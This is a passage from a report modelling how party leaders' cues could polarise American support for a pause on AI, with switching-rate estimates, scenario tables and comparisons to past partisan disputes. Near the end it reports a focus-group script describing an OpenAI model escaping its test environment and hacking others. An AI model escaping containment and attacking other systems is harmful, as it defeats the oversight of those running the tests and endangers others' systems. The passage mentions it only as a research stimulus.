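| One-tenth | Trump and Obama cues, three days later | 27 | 29 | 49% |
| One-fifth | The same cues at once; one legislator's letter | 31 | 37 | 44% |
| One-quarter | Assumed above | 34 | 40 | 41% |
| One-third | Letters from seven legislators | 37 | 46 | 37% |
| Two-fifths | Danish government voters on unemployment benefits | 40 | 51 | 34% |

A tenth is probably too low for a long dispute, because it comes from people who saw a cue only once and had three days to forget it. Two-fifths is probably too high, because the Danish parties were united and their reversal dominated the news.

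A pause is hard to classify as liberal or conservative, which suggests a rate toward the high end of that range, given what Chong and Mullinix found. Low trust in the parties and their leaders on AI suggests a lower rate. Labow reports that 39% of adults thought neither party could do a good job on AI. In the September 15–16 poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were unsure.

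### Comparison with real disputes

If a quarter switch, the gap between the parties grows by 16 points in eight weeks. The gap over Danish unemployment benefits grew by the same amount in about two months. The match is partly luck, because nearly all of the movement in Denmark came from government voters, whereas in this estimate support falls by 11 points among Republicans and rises by 5 among Democrats.

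Mail voting is a better comparison, because Trump attacked a policy that many Republicans liked. The calculation is too fast for this case. It widens the AI gap by 17 points over nine weeks, while the gap on a national absentee voting law grew by 10. Pew found that the gap on early and absentee voting grew by 20 points over two and a half years, close to the calculation's limit of 19.5, but almost all of that change came from Republicans. It may therefore be wrong to use a single switching rate for both parties. The rate may be higher for Trump's supporters and lower for Democrats.

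The gap between the parties on climate change grew by only about 3 points a year, which is too slow for any plausible switching rate to explain. If a quarter of voters who hear the cue switch, the calculation matches that pace only when about 0.3% of those who haven't yet heard it hear it each week. The rate may have been that low because Republican leaders were too divided to give a clear cue.

The polls on AI itself are a weak test of this estimate. Under the main assumptions, two weeks of cues from Trump would lower YouGov's July figure for Republicans from 56% to 51%. AP-NORC found 54% about two weeks after his remarks. Both 51% and 56% are within that poll's margin of error, so Trump could have had the assumed effect or none. Among Democrats, two weeks of clear cues from their own leaders would have produced only 71%, but AP-NORC found 76%.

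### Four scenarios

Each scenario in the table starts from AP-NORC's figures and runs for twelve weeks. Each week, the cue reaches a fifth of the voters who have not yet heard it.

| Scenario | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 76% | 54% | 22 | 65% |
| Both parties united and opposed | 82% | 41% | 40 | 62% |
| Republicans divided | 82% | 48% | 34 | 65% |
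| Democrats silent | 76% | 41% | 35 | 59% |
| Leaders of both parties in favor | 82% | 65% | 17 | 73% |

The second scenario was closest to the Republican side of the dispute in fall 2026, when ABC News found that many of the party's candidates disagreed with Trump on technology. It assumes that their dissent halves the share of Republican pause supporters who switch, from a quarter to an eighth. That is a guess, and it may overstate the effect of dissent, given Agadjanian's experiment and the dispute over Syria. If dissent made no difference here either, the result would be the same as with a united party.

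The Democratic side looked more like the third scenario. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* that neither party was willing to take advantage of the public's mistrust of AI companies before the midterms. If Democratic leaders stay silent, the gap between the parties is narrower than it would be in an open fight, but total support for a pause is the lowest of the four scenarios. Trump's cue turns some Republicans against a pause, while the Democrats who oppose it get no cue to support it. Supporters of a pause who want Democratic leaders to stay quiet so that the issue doesn't become partisan would be relying on Trump to stay quiet too.

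Silence could also reduce news coverage, since journalists would have less conflict to report. If half as many of the remaining voters heard Trump's position each week, Republican support would be 44% after twelve weeks instead of 41%.

The fourth scenario would require Trump to reverse his position. It narrows the gap because Republican support has more room to rise, and it is the only scenario in which a clear majority of Republicans support a pause. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) suggests that they might accept a reversal. In May 2026, 47% of Republican voters strongly supported and 30% somewhat supported a plan for government safety testing of AI when told that Trump was considering it.

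The poll had no comparison group that read about the plan without Trump's name. A month later, the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of Republicans favored a bill requiring tests. If Trump's name explained the whole 5-point difference, adding it would have shifted about a fifth of the Republicans who weren't already in favor, in line with the measured rates. But the two questions differed in too many ways to treat this match as more than a coincidence.

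An agreement with China would be the easiest way for Trump to change position without appearing to give in. In focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in summer 2026, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

### What the calculation leaves out

An AI accident could move both parties at once. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, named after an AI company, in which an OpenAI model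 had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Both liberals and conservatives then took the danger much more seriously.

The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Jungherr and colleagues tested a different kind of bad news in a separate experiment with 1,985 people. Support for stopping AI was 29% in the control group and 38% among those who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns, with no party singled out. The reading therefore persuaded about one in eight of the people who wouldn't otherwise have supported a stop. If an accident persuaded the same share of non-supporters in both parties after twelve weeks of partisan conflict, Republican support would recover from 41% to 49% and the gap between the parties would narrow from 40 points to 35. Republican support might recover less if Trump blamed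 the accident on something other than AI.

Job losses could have a similar effect, but the direction of the gap would depend on who lost work and whom they blamed. Democrats already expect more harm to employment. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran an experiment on how 6,000 Americans and Canadians weigh lost jobs against lower prices. That trade-off is closer to the choice voters would face than a question about AI's speed, but the experiment didn't test what happens when party leaders take sides on it.

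The calculation only partly accounts for backlash. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade deal, and support fell both when people's own party opposed the deal and when the other party backed it. When both parties' leaders speak, the switching rate already includes some backlash, because the experiment with Trump and Obama showed people both men's positions together. The scenario in which Democratic leaders stay silent doesn't include it. If Trump's opposition moved Democratic voters toward a pause at half the rate it moved Republican voters away, the gap in that scenario would be 37 points instead of 35.

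The calculation doesn't allow for voters switching back, although the effect of a cue fades when leaders stop repeating it. It also gives every voter the same chance of hearing the cue and the same chance of following it. But people who follow politics closely would hear it first, so the earliest polls might show more sorting by party among them than in the public as a whole.

Finally, it assumes that nobody changes party. In the main example, 63 Republicans stop supporting a pause and 28 Democrats start supporting one. If those people had kept their opinions and switched parties instead, the gap would be almost the same, at 38 points, but total support would still be 650 out of 1,000. Few people leave a party over one issue, so most of the growth in the gap would probably come from changed opinions, and total support would fall by nearly as much as the main example shows.
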